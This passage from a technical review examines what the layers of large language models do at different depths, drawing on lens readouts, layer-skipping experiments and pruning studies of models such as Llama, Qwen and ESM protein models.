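Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe a different change with depth, which they call "guess-then-refine". They used the tuned lens to follow the top prediction through the layers of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. On Wikipedia text, more than 75% of the top predictions at Pythia's first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of its final predictions. Around 80% of these early guesses differed from the final answer, as did almost all the first-layer guesses that were rare tokens.

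This is a movement from common words to words that fit the context, which isn't the same as a movement from concrete to abstract. The early predictions may also reflect the lens rather than the model. When Gupta and colleagues used the logit lens, they found the opposite pattern, in which rare tokens dominated the early readouts. They attributed this to the logit lens failing to decode early vectors, and checked the tuned lens in two ways. The average probability it gave each token closely matched that of the model's final layer. They also retrained it on Pythia with "the" weighted 1,000 times less, and "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers.

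These checks suggest that the lens doesn't exaggerate common tokens. But a lens that could read nothing from a vector would do best by always giving the model's average prediction, which would match the average probabilities and rank common tokens first. Common words in early readouts could therefore mean that the model's early prediction favors them, or that the model hasn't begun to form a prediction.

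The same problem affects the results by type of word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. But a lens that predicted "the" by default would be right early whenever the model's final prediction was "the". To check the results, Gupta and colleagues simulated early exit, comparing each layer's top token with the final prediction. At layer 10, the two matched almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. This test also used the tuned lens, so it can't rule out that explanation.

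The results on factual recall are harder to attribute to token frequency, because names are rarely among the most common tokens. When Pythia correctly recalled a three-token answer (such as "New York City"), the first token reached the top rank at layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. One-token answers reached it around layer 15. "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text, but it is no less abstract than "New", so these differences have more to do with how predictable a token is than with how abstract it is. The gap between one-token answers and longer ones disappeared when the models recalled a wrong fact.

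Gupta and colleagues also followed the answers to four tasks with fixed options, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU and the classification of film reviews as positive or negative. In the first half of the network, the valid options rose to the top ranks. In the second half, the order of the options changed until the model settled on one.

Activation patching confirmed part of this without using a lens. The researchers took the vector at the answer position while Pythia processed a film review, and copied that vector into the same layer of a run on an exam question. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but in a later layer the copied vector made it answer "positive" or "negative". The tuned lens predicted where this switch would occur in three of the models. It failed on Llama3-8B, where tokens close to the valid answers, such as "neutral"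 or a lowercase letter, ranked among the top tokens and delayed the predicted switch.

The patching shows that by the later layers the vector is tied to one task's set of answers. Gupta and colleagues call what follows "reasoning" between the options, but the experiment doesn't show how the model chooses. The model could be weighing each option's content or adding up weak preferences for particular letters.

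### When the final layers change an answer

Final layers can also change a prediction for reasons that have little to do with abstraction. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) gave GPT-2 small 225 prompts of the form "As we all know, the capital of France is". In logit-lens readouts, the country became prominent at layer 9 and the capital overtook it at layer 10, but the probabilities of both then dropped sharply before the output. The final layer's attention step lowered the answer's probability by bringing in common tokens such as "and". Its feed-forward step also lowered it, by moving the vector away from the answer and towards an average of all tokens, weighted by how common they are. Undoing both effects raised the correct answer's probability from 5.53% to 25.93%.

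Lv and colleagues interpret this as protection against overconfidence. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a confident mistake incurs a large penalty. Real text after "the capital of France is" often continues with something other than "Paris", and GPT-2 tended towards safer words such as "not". The model can therefore represent the correct capital internally and still give it a low probability. Curth and colleagues' readouts on family stories also dip in the final layers.

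Later work supports the general idea. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons in the final layer of Pythia 410M that affect how close the output is to overall token frequencies. The less certain a model was, the closer its output tended to be to those frequencies.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes at every eighth layer to estimate how likely a whole answer was to be right. Averaged over several open models, this information was easiest to decode around layers 16 to 24, though the spacing of the probes makes that location approximate. The estimates often matched actual accuracy less well in the final layers. The two results are compatible because confidence that "Paris" is correct is different from confidence that "Paris" is the next token.

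Final layers can make an answer worse by following the prompt too closely. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested 11 models on 14 text-classification datasets, using prompts whose worked examples had systematically wrong labels. In the early layers, accuracy under the logit lens rose much as it did with correct examples. Accuracy with the wrong examples then fell, diverging from accuracy with the correct ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this divergence began between layers 13 and 14 on almost every dataset.

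Zeroing everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7% when the earlier examples had wrong labels, and lowered it slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%, when the labels were correct. With wrong labels, the gains were much smaller in GPT2-XL (42.0% to 44.6%) and GPT-NeoX (45.2% to 46.1%). In GPT-J, zeroing only the late attention steps worked almost as well as zeroing whole layers, but zeroing only the late feed-forward steps barely helped. Halawi and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few attention heads (the separate units of an attention step) that copied wrong labels from earlier examples.

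The later layers aren't necessarily less abstract just because accuracy peaks midway here. To copy the incorrect label that the examples give to the current text's class, an attention head has to find earlier examples of that class. Halawi and colleagues suggest that these heads appear late because they depend on complex features that earlier layers don't contain, such as whether an example's label is correct. If so, the late layers lower accuracy by doing something fairly sophisticated. The tuned lens paper later extended this work to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a model's input. The newest model in the original experiments was Llama2-7B, so current models may behave differently.

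### How far the studies agree

The clearest disagreement about which layers give the best scores is between two studies that used the same benchmark, MTEB. Skean and colleagues often found the best scores near the middle of the network. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on most kinds of task, scores improve from the early to the middle layers, dip, and then recover, typically peaking in the last few layers, though not always at the very last. The two studies used different selections of tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Both contradict the assumption that the final layer is always best.

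Abstract content rises through the early layers and falls at the very end, but the pattern in between depends on the measure. Probes for word meaning perform best in the middle layers. Embedding scores peak anywhere from the middle to just before the end. Claude's persistent concepts extend from about a third of the way through to shortly before the output. A broad plateau would fit these results better than a peak at one layer. In a typical language model, a layer at 60% of depth probably holds more abstract content than the first or last layer, but these studies don't establish whether it holds more than a layer at 40% or 80%.

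## How much late layers change, and what depends on them

In many large language models, layers in the second half change the residual stream less than layers in the first half do. These second-half layers also have little effect on one another or on how the model processes later tokens, but they matter for predicting the next token. Much of the evidence comes from Csordás and colleagues, who measured what each layer adds to the stream and then skipped layers one at a time. They tested Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. Their main case is Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 80 layers, on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

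### The size and direction of a contribution

A layer's contribution is the vector it adds to the stream, and its relative size is the length of that vector divided by the length of the stream it enters:

u(l) = h(l+1) − h(l)

relative size = ‖u(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

A relative size of 0.1 means the layer moved the vector by 10% of its length. In Llama 3.1 70B, this measure drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers, which make larger changes again. The 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions show the same pattern. In the Qwen 3 models, contributions decline less in later layers. The 32-billion-parameter version is a clear exception to the Llama pattern because it uses all its layers, and its early layers matter less than its late ones.

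The second measure is the cosine similarity between a contribution and the stream:

c(l) = u(l) · h(l) / (‖u(l)‖ ‖h(l)‖)

It ranges from −1 to 1. A value near zero means that the layer writes in a direction the stream doesn't already point in, which would fit adding new content. A negative value fits erasing something, and a positive value fits strengthening what is already there. If r is the relative size, the length of the stream changes according to

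‖h(l+1)‖² = ‖h(l)‖² (1 + 2rc + r²)

so a contribution with r = 0.1 lengthens the stream by 0.5% if c is 0, and by about 5% if c is 0.5.

Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between layers' contributions and the stream, and found a clear transition between the two halves of the network. The pattern was broadly consistent across the models they tested. Comparing the whole stream before and after each layer would have hidden this transition, because the two nearly always point in almost the same direction. But cosine similarity can't identify what a layer adds. It can be positive whether a contribution strengthens the correct answer or a common but irrelevant direction.

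### Skipping one layer at a time

To find out what depends on a layer, Csordás and colleagues ran the same text through the model twice, once normally and once with layer s skipped, so that the stream passed it unchanged. For each later layer l, they measured

relative change = ‖u(l) − ũ(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

where ũ(l) is the layer's contribution in the second run. They took the largest change they found, not the average. They also compared the two output distributions, p and p̃, using ‖p − p̃‖, which is 0 if nothing changes and at most √2.

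Skipping a layer in the first half changed the contributions of later layers far more than skipping one in the second half. If layer 60 depended on a result computed in layer 50, skipping layer 50 should have changed what layer 60 contributed. Most pairs of late layers showed little sign of such a change.

Skipping a late layer changed the predicted probabilities about as much as skipping an early one when the comparison included the prediction at the token where the layer was skipped. The large difference between the two halves of the model was in their effect on predictions for future tokens. The wording in the paper's abstract, that skipping second-half layers has a much smaller effect on "output predictions", is easy to misread because it doesn't make this distinction.

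To isolate a layer's effects on later tokens, the researchers skipped the layer only for tokens up to a chosen position. They then measured the layers' contributions and the model's predictions at the tokens after that position, where every layer ran normally. Any change there had to come through attention to the earlier tokens. Skipping second-half layers had very little effect in this test. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B to follow instructions made all layers somewhat more important for future predictions, but the difference between the halves remained.

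Part of this difference follows from the architecture. Other positions can read a layer's output only through the attention steps of the layers above it. Layer 10 of 80 has 70 such steps above it, and layer 79 has one. No other position reads the last layer's output, so skipping that layer for earlier tokens cannot affect later ones. The sharp drop near the middle is still informative, because dozens of attention steps remain after a layer just past the midpoint, and any of them could carry its output to other positions.

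The test also holds the text fixed, which by design excludes one way that late layers affect future tokens. In ordinary use, a late layer that changes the model's choice from "12" to "15" affects everything the model writes afterwards.

### Late layers on real tasks

The difference between current and future tokens also appears on whole tasks. In *POP* (2026), He, Fu and colleagues skipped roughly the last third of the layers for every prompt token except the last one, and ran all the layers for the last prompt token and every generated token. Attention in the upper layers could still read the prompt, but only in the state it had reached before the skipped layers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.7% to 77.3%. A method that removed a quarter of the layers for all tokens, including the generated ones, reduced it to 0.4%. The two methods didn't remove exactly the same layers, but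 that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested whether late layers still need to read from earlier tokens. They asked models for the capital of Italy and replaced the vector for "Italy" with the vector for "France" from another prompt. Replacing it in the lower layers changed the answer to "Paris". When they replaced it in the top third, the models still answered "Rome", so the models had already moved the information about the country to the position where they would use it.

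The results were more complicated for sums of single digits. Llemma-7B, a model fine-tuned for maths, did about as well as before when the researchers froze the earlier tokens' vectors halfway through the network and had every later layer read the frozen copies. When they instead removed attention from the upper layers, its accuracy fell to chance, no matter how few layers they changed. So the late layers did read the earlier tokens, but the information they needed was already in those tokens' vectors by the middle of the network.

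Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding*, found a similar limit in longer answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to process prompt tokens, apart from a marker at the start of the text, through only the first 24 of its 32 layers. Its average score over 11 benchmarks was 51.2, against 51.4 for a model fine-tuned with all the layers. When they also stopped generated tokens from attending to one another in the top eight layers, the average fell to 47.2, with losses in every category. This is consistent with the skipping experiments, because blocking attention also cuts off content that earlier layers wrote. But even if late layers hardly affect future tokens, we shouldn't conclude that they ignore other tokens.

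### Why contribution size misleads

In most current models, each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, while the stream itself keeps growing. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation. Suppose every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. The cross terms average out to zero, so after L layers

E‖h‖² = L

and the stream has a typical length of √L. After four layers its length is about 2, and the next layer's contribution has a relative size of 50%. After 64 layers its length is about 8, and an equally long contribution has a relative size of 12.5%. A later layer has to write a longer vector to turn the stream by the same angle. Trained models do produce longer contributions in later layers, but in Llama these don't keep pace with the stream.

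This growth also affects the skipping results. If a late layer changes the direction of the residual stream only slightly, skipping it gives the layers above almost the same normalised input, so their outputs usually change little. The small relative size of late layers' updates and their weak effects on later layers are therefore partly the same finding, measured in two ways.

Before the final prediction, the last normalisation divides the whole sum by a single number, the length of the final stream. In the random example with 80 layers, that length is about 8.9, so every contribution ends up at about 11% of it, whether it came from layer 5 or layer 75. The early contribution had a larger relative size when it was written only because less had accumulated by then. Early layers have extra influence because many other layers use their output.

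Direction matters as well. Suppose the stream has a length of 100, and the model slightly prefers token A to token B. Ignoring the final normalisation, let A's score be 0.4 higher. The difference between the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix,

d = w(B) − w(A)

is the direction that separates them, and suppose it has length 1. Then d · h = −0.4. If a late layer adds exactly d, the new difference is

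d · (h + d) = −0.4 + 1 = 0.6

and B now wins. If these are the only two tokens, B's probability rises from 40% to 65%. The layer changed the stream by 1%, and the vectors before and after it have a cosine similarity of about 0.99995. Another layer could add a vector of length 50 at right angles to d, changing the stream by 50%, without affecting the choice between A and B at all.

Late layers are well placed to make small changes of this kind because the residual stream is by then nearly in the coordinates that the output step uses.

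### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame the weakness of late layers on where models apply normalisation. Most current models use pre-normalisation, which leaves the stream itself unscaled. The original transformer used post-normalisation, which rescales the stream itself after each addition and so prevents it from growing. For a step f in a pre-normalised model, the derivative is

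∂/∂x [x + f(norm(x))] = I + f′(norm(x)) norm′(x)

where I is the identity matrix. Doubling the length of x halves norm′(x). As the stream grows, the second term shrinks and the derivative approaches the identity.

The paper's lemma allows the variance of the stream to grow anywhere from linearly to exponentially with depth, although the paper describes the growth as exponential. The lemma also assumes that weights and vectors are independent and normally distributed, which is unlikely to hold in a trained model. In a 12-layer model with 130 million parameters, the variance in the last layer reached about 175 during training, while the first layers stayed fairly stable.

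The best evidence that normalisation matters comes from Sun and colleagues, who trained a pre-normalised and a post-normalised model that were otherwise identical, each with 130 million parameters. In the pre-normalised model, removing a single layer after the first usually had a negligible effect on a science-question benchmark. In the post-normalised model, the early layers were dispensable and the late layers mattered. Because the two models had the same training data and number of layers, it is hard to see weak late layers as a general fact about how much thinking language requires.

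A layer whose derivative is close to the identity passes small changes to its input through almost unaltered, but it can still be useful. A layer that added the same vector d to every input would have a derivative of exactly I, and it would still reverse the choice in the example above.

Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input at layer l by 1/√l. In the 130-million-parameter model, this limited the variance to about 25, and removing late layers hurt performance more than it did without the scaling. In a 1-billion-parameter model, it reduced perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 17.02 to 15.71.

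Researchers disagree about why LayerNorm Scaling helps. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) repeated the layer-skipping analysis on models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and found that LayerNorm Scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers rather than increasing the use of later ones. Models that started with fewer layers and gained more during training did use their later layers more. A model can therefore perform better without relying more on its final layers.

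Adding layers to ordinary pre-normalised models can evidently improve predictions even when each late layer makes only a small change. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports tests with up to 512 layers, in which pre-normalised models kept improving up to 256 layers, more than three times the depth of Llama 3.1 70B. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers.

### The same pattern in proteins

If late layers were weak because of something about language or about reasoning in words, models trained on other data shouldn't show the same weakness. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, looked for it in 26 protein language models from seven families. These models predict amino acids in a protein much as other models predict words. Some predict the next amino acid, while others fill in hidden ones using context from both sides. The second kind has no obvious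 "future tokens", so the researchers hid 15% of the amino acids, skipped a layer at a random set of positions, and measured the effect at the hidden positions where they hadn't skipped it.

In most model families, skipping early or middle layers had large effects on later computation, while skipping late layers had small ones. This difference was often greater in larger models. In the largest ESM2 model, which has 15 billion parameters, skipping many of the second-half layers, one at a time, had little effect on the layers above. The tuned lens also showed that the top prediction was often in place well before the final layer, with later layers mostly adjusting its probability. But ESM2 chooses among only about 20 amino acids, so an early readout can match the final choice more easily than it could with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

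One exception is ESM3, which takes both a protein's sequence and its three-dimensional structure as input. Its weakest effects were mostly in the early layers. Its ability to predict the effects of mutations barely improved until after the first 60% of the network. Over that first 60%, the vectors it produced from sequence alone closely resembled those from structure alone. Siji and colleagues suggest that ESM3 uses its early layers to bring the two kinds of input into a common form and does its main computation afterwards.

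In ProGen3, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token uses only part of the feed-forward network, the contrast between early and late layers didn't grow with model size. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) links this kind of design in text models to slower growth in variance and better use of late layers. But ProGen3 also differs from the other protein models in other ways, so this design may not explain the result.

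The protein results make it less likely that weak late layers are specific to text. They fit an explanation based on architecture and training, but ESM3, a transformer, does much of its useful computation in late layers.

### From "refines the output" to "does not reason"

Csordás and colleagues conclude that layers in the second half of a model mainly refine the probabilities for the current token and don't build further on one another's results. They call it surprising and seemingly wasteful to use half the layers this way, since most tasks depend only on the few most likely tokens.

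But "refining" covers changes of very different importance. Moving two tokens' probabilities from 55% and 45% to 45% and 55% changes the answer and gives ‖p − p̃‖ = 0.14, while moving them from 99% and 1% to 79% and 21% gives 0.28 without changing the answer. To tell whether late layers settle answers or only adjust confidence, researchers would need to count how often skipping a late layer turns a right answer into a wrong one. Even that count wouldn't show whether the layer was comparing evidence for two answers or just raising the probability of the more common word.

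The results bear more directly on the serial-step claim. A long chain of reasoning steps in the second half would require late layers to depend on one another, and the experiments found little such dependence. This is evidence against such chains, at least in the Llama models on these problems. It isn't conclusive, because an intermediate result could be a small part of a layer's contribution, or other layers could compensate for a skipped one. The results are also compatible with a chain that finishes in the first half, and with late layers that weigh evidence in parallel. Csordás and colleagues tested for chains more directly by erasing tokens' vectors at different depths.

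They reported maximum effects, so if a late layer's effect on future tokens is small, no position they tested was an important exception. But a large maximum can come from a single token, so the finding that late layers matter for current predictions is weak evidence of how often they do. He et al. averaged over many examples, which provides a useful check. They attached a multiplier to each layer's output and estimated the layer's importance from the average squared slope of the model's error with respect to that multiplier. In Llama-3.1-8B, importance for generated tokens rose with depth and was highest in the final layers, while importance for prompt tokens fell almost to zero there. The slopes describe the effect of slightly changing a layer's output better than the effect of removing the layer, but they support the same distinction between current and future tokens.

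Ten problems are too few to rule out rare cases, and all ten were of one type. Using maths problems does strengthen the result, because earlier studies had found that models tolerate skipped layers on most tasks but not on maths, where later steps should need earlier results. GSM8K was therefore a reasonable place to look for late layers that build on one another. They may still do so on problems that a model can't solve by writing out small steps, but GSM8K solutions consist almost entirely of such steps.

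## What breaks when layers are removed

Some open models can lose a quarter to half of their layers and still do well on multiple-choice exams, but the same pruning often ruins their ability to solve maths problems in writing. Layer pruning removes layers permanently, with or without retraining, so it is a more drastic test than the single-layer skipping of Csordás and colleagues. The damage depends on which layers are removed, the task, and the length of the model's answers.

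### The case for redundant layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for blocks of layers that barely turn the residual stream. For a block of n layers starting at layer l, they measured the angle between the vector that enters the block and the vector that leaves it:

d = (1/π) arccos [ h(l) · h(l+n) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+n)‖) ]

A d of 0 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0.5 means they are at right angles. The researchers averaged d over many texts, removed the block with the smallest average, and joined the layers on either side. They then "healed" the model with a small amount of fine-tuning on web text. In Llama-2 models, accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat until 45–55% of the layers were gone, then fell abruptly to chance. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the first Qwen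 models. The smallest angles were mostly among the deeper layers, but blocks that included the final layer had some of the largest.

Other abilities were less robust. Llama-2-70B's scores on the GSM8K maths problems dropped with any amount of pruning, as did its scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. Gromov and colleagues thought deep layers might matter either for reasoning or for writing long answers in general. To test which, they had the pruned models write a chain of thought before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range of pruning, so they favoured the reasoning explanation. This is weak evidence, because writing out its reasoning had lowered even the unpruned model's accuracy from about 69% to 43%, and few of these questions may have needed written steps.

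Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, ranked single layers by a similar measure, Block Influence:

BI(l) = 1 − average cosine similarity between h(l) and h(l+1)

The layers with the lowest scores were removed without retraining. When Llama2-13B lost 10 of its 40 layers, its MMLU score fell from 55.0 to 52.2 according to the paper's text, or to 54.7 according to its main results table. When Llama2-7B lost 9 of its 32 layers, its MMLU score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.67. In a version of the model with lower numerical precision, the same amount of pruning raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8 but barely changed the MMLU score. A model can evidently become much worse at predicting text and still do about as well on this exam.

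Block Influence, like other measures of how much a layer changes the residual stream, gives a very low score to a layer that makes only a small change, even if that change reverses the model's choice of token. Pruning by Block Influence would therefore remove such a layer among the first.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) skipped the middle layers of Llama2-7B, reversed them, shuffled them, or replaced them all with copies of the centre layer, without retraining the model. Copying did the most damage, and skipping did more than shuffling or reversing. The middle layers can therefore make some use of one another's output when run out of order, but they don't all do the same job.

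In another experiment, the middle layers ran in parallel, with every layer given the same input and their outputs averaged. This directly tests the claim that layers work as serial steps, since no layer in the group can use what another has computed. Scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, where they fell steeply. In one problem, the parallel model set up the right multiplication but worked out 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. Passing the averaged output through the parallel layers several times helped, and the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers involved. Both results suggest that some layers need others to run first. However, GSM8K was the only one of the five benchmarks that required a worked, multi-step answer, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of maths from that of answer length.

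### Choosing an answer and writing one

Which layers appear to matter can depend on how a model's answers are scored. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in several ways. Under likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, only the first few layers mattered much. When the model had to generate its answer, removing middle and deeper layers also caused substantial drops in score.

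Likelihood scoring is easier to pass because it ignores everything outside the list of possible answers. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 60% and "Sydney" 10%. After pruning, it gives "Canberra" 8%, "Sydney" 3% and "Australia" 30%. Likelihood scoring still marks the model as correct because "Canberra" is more likely than the other listed cities, but if the model writes its most likely token, its answer starts with "Australia".

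*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports this pattern on real questions. Before pruning, the model could answer each question both in its own words and by choosing from a list of options. After pruning, models often failed to produce the answer but still picked it from the list, so the knowledge was still present but no longer determined what they wrote.

Which layers can be removed depends on the ability being tested. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) pruned three 8-billion-parameter models to preserve either the prediction of ordinary text or correct answers to commonsense questions. When the goal was text prediction, the removable layers mostly formed a continuous run from the middle of the network towards the end. When it was commonsense answers, they were more scattered. With the simplest selection method, removing seven layers from Llama-3.1-8B to preserve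 text prediction raised average perplexity from 10.3 to 21.0. Removing seven to preserve commonsense answers raised it to 166, but the model still averaged 62.5% on six question-answering benchmarks, down from 75.9% before pruning.

Tests of whether two layers are interchangeable can also give different results. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared overwriting one layer with another's weights against exchanging the two layers' positions. On Qwen3-8B, removing the layers chosen by the exchange test did several times less damage than removing those chosen by the overwriting test. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests worked equally well. Calling a layer redundant therefore makes little sense without specifying the purpose and the test.

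### Small faults in long answers

A drop in written maths doesn't show by itself that the missing layers did the reasoning. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and every error is independent and fatal, its chance of completing n tokens without a mistake is pⁿ. For p = 0.99 and n = 200,

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

so a fault that costs 1% on a one-token test costs 87% on a 200-token answer. Real errors are neither independent nor always fatal. A model may notice a slip and correct it, or use the slip as a premise for what follows. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) describes the second problem in a pruned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, where deviations at early steps persisted and spread to later ones.

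Models tolerate less pruning when they have to reason for longer. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) gave models between 512 and 8,192 thinking tokens to answer competition maths and graduate-level science questions. The unpruned Qwen3-8B scored higher with more tokens. It kept most of this improvement after one layer was removed, but after two or three were removed, its scores were much lower and extra tokens hardly helped. A smaller reasoning model, s1.1-7B, scored much worse after losing a single layer.

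Pruned models often got stuck in loops. When the researchers removed layers by Block Influence, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that repeated the same long string at least ten times rose from 10% to 40% after one removal and to 100% after two. Verbatim repetition can't be the whole problem, though, because fine-tuning on up to 10,000 worked solutions nearly eliminated these loops without restoring the benefit of longer thinking. Penalising repeated words or changing how randomly the model picked its tokens didn't restore it either.

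As more layers are removed, a model's answers can get shorter without the model recovering its ability to solve problems. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on problems from AIME, a US maths competition. When the share of layers removed rose from 30% to 60%, the average answer shrank from 7,806 tokens to 1,564, and the share of problems solved at least once in 512 attempts fell from 5.6% to zero. Many of the answers ended normally but were wrong.

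### Arithmetic in a single token

To rule out effects of answer length, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, asked questions with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" They checked only whether the correct digit was the model's top choice for the next token. Across three model families, average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 29% when they pruned 25% of the layers. Because they scored only one token, repetition and compounding errors can't explain this loss. Fine-tuning on answers written by the unpruned model raised accuracy only to 51.1%.

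The same faults appeared in longer solutions. In one word problem, a pruned model correctly found that Gary had 32 chickens, each laying 6 eggs a day, but then gave 32 × 6 as 364. When the researchers removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B, roughly the same removals did the most harm on single-digit sums and on GSM8K. Llama and Qwen still wrote fluent text after losing layers near those whose removal most harmed maths and coding. News summaries also lost little quality after most single-layer removals, even though they take many tokens to write.

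This evidence supports the conclusion that removing certain layers damages basic operations that reasoning depends on, and that long answers make the damage worse. It doesn't establish that deep layers do the reasoning, because a model that can't multiply 32 by 6 will fail a word problem that requires that step even if every layer involved in planning the solution is intact.

### The layers that maths depends on

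In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) disabled one layer at a time by setting its weights to zero, which amounts to skipping it. Disabling layer 23 did by far the most damage to maths in Qwen2.5-7B, while layers 15 and 18 mattered most in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing such layers cut maths accuracy by 60–80%, and in some cases to almost nothing. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were only 10–30%, and no single layer stood out.

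The researchers repeated this on four versions of each model: the original, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In each model, the same layers were critical across all four versions, regardless of the problem's difficulty. Post-training can make a model much better at maths, so this improvement doesn't seem to require moving the important computation to later layers.

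TriviaQA answers are short, so the comparison with maths has the same length problem as the earlier studies. The single-digit test partly addresses this for Llama, where damage was also concentrated near the middle. It isn't fully independent confirmation, because several researchers worked on both papers.

These layers may not be specific to maths either. When Shrestha and colleagues removed layer 23 from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the model began to leave brackets unclosed in computer code, so the layer may help the model handle exact symbols in general. Nepal and colleagues suggest that the critical layers mix information from different kinds of tokens, such as numbers and operators. They base this on how the vectors cluster in one long prompt per task, and call the analysis exploratory.

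Wang and colleagues removed each layer of s1.1-7B in turn and reported that nearly all of them mattered for AIME problems. This seems to contradict the idea that only a few layers are critical, especially since s1.1-7B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, in which layer 23 stood out. Both results could hold if small errors compound over long answers. If removing an ordinary layer leaves a model 99.99% reliable per token, it will still complete 98% of 200-token answers without an error, but only 45% of 8,000-token ones. The damage would be nearly invisible on GSM8K, where answers are short, and severe on AIME, where they are long. Nobody has measured reliability per token after removing layers, so this is only a possible explanation.

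### What a removal can and can't show

Removing a layer, which researchers also call ablating it, shows how well the rest of the network performs without it. This differs from showing what the layer does, partly because removal changes the input to the next layer. If layer l−1 is missing, layer l works from h(l−1) instead of h(l):

h′(l+1) = h(l−1) + f(h(l−1))

where f stands for everything layer l does. The layer now has to process a kind of vector that it never received in training. Some of the damage may come from its mishandling of this input, and not from the loss of anything that layer l−1 contributed. Gromov and colleagues found evidence of such a mismatch when they tried simply removing the deepest layers other than the last. Without healing, this method did much worse than choosing layers by angle. After healing, the two methods were almost equal. They concluded that the fine-tuning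 had mainly repaired the join, and hadn't taught the model new knowledge.

Another complication is self-repair, in which other layers compensate for the missing one. Suppose layer A raises the right digit's score from 0 to 2, and a later layer B raises it to 3. Without A, B adds all 3, and the output doesn't change. Without B, the score is 2, and without either layer it is 0. Removing the layers one at a time would suggest that A does nothing and B contributes 1, even though together they contribute 3. Real models may not work like this, but Kim and colleagues point out that the effects of removing several layers generally don't add up, because each removal changes what later layers receive.

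When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half of the network, what later layers added changed little. Self-repair would have changed it, so self-repair is a better explanation for harmless removals early in the network than for those near the end.

Retraining makes the results harder to interpret. If a pruned model recovers, the remaining layers may have learned to do what the removed layers did, so recovery doesn't show that the removed layers did nothing in the original model. If the model doesn't recover, it may have had too little training. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of pruned models on GSM8K solutions, which restored much of the lost accuracy without the missing layers. Llama-3.1-8B went from 0.9% to 51.5%, against 79.3% before pruning, and Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.1% to 65.2%, against 89.4%.

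They also tested Minitron, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with half its layers removed and then trained on about 94 billion tokens. It still had large deficits in simple arithmetic after further fine-tuning. But its developers reported stronger results after additional training that the public version hadn't gone through.

### The latest layers or particular layers?

In the pruning studies, removing particular layers does the most damage. These layers are mostly from the middle of the network onwards, and their positions differ between models. If later layers generally did more of the reasoning, the damage should instead increase the closer the removed layer is to the output. The table lists the most damaging single-layer removals on maths, with layers numbered from 0. It excludes the very first layers, because models often can't write coherent text without them.

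| Model | Number of layers | Most damaging removals | Position in the network | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15, 18 | 50%, 59% | Nepal and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 23 | 86% | Nepal and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 6, 23, 35 | 19%, 67%, 100% | Song and colleagues |

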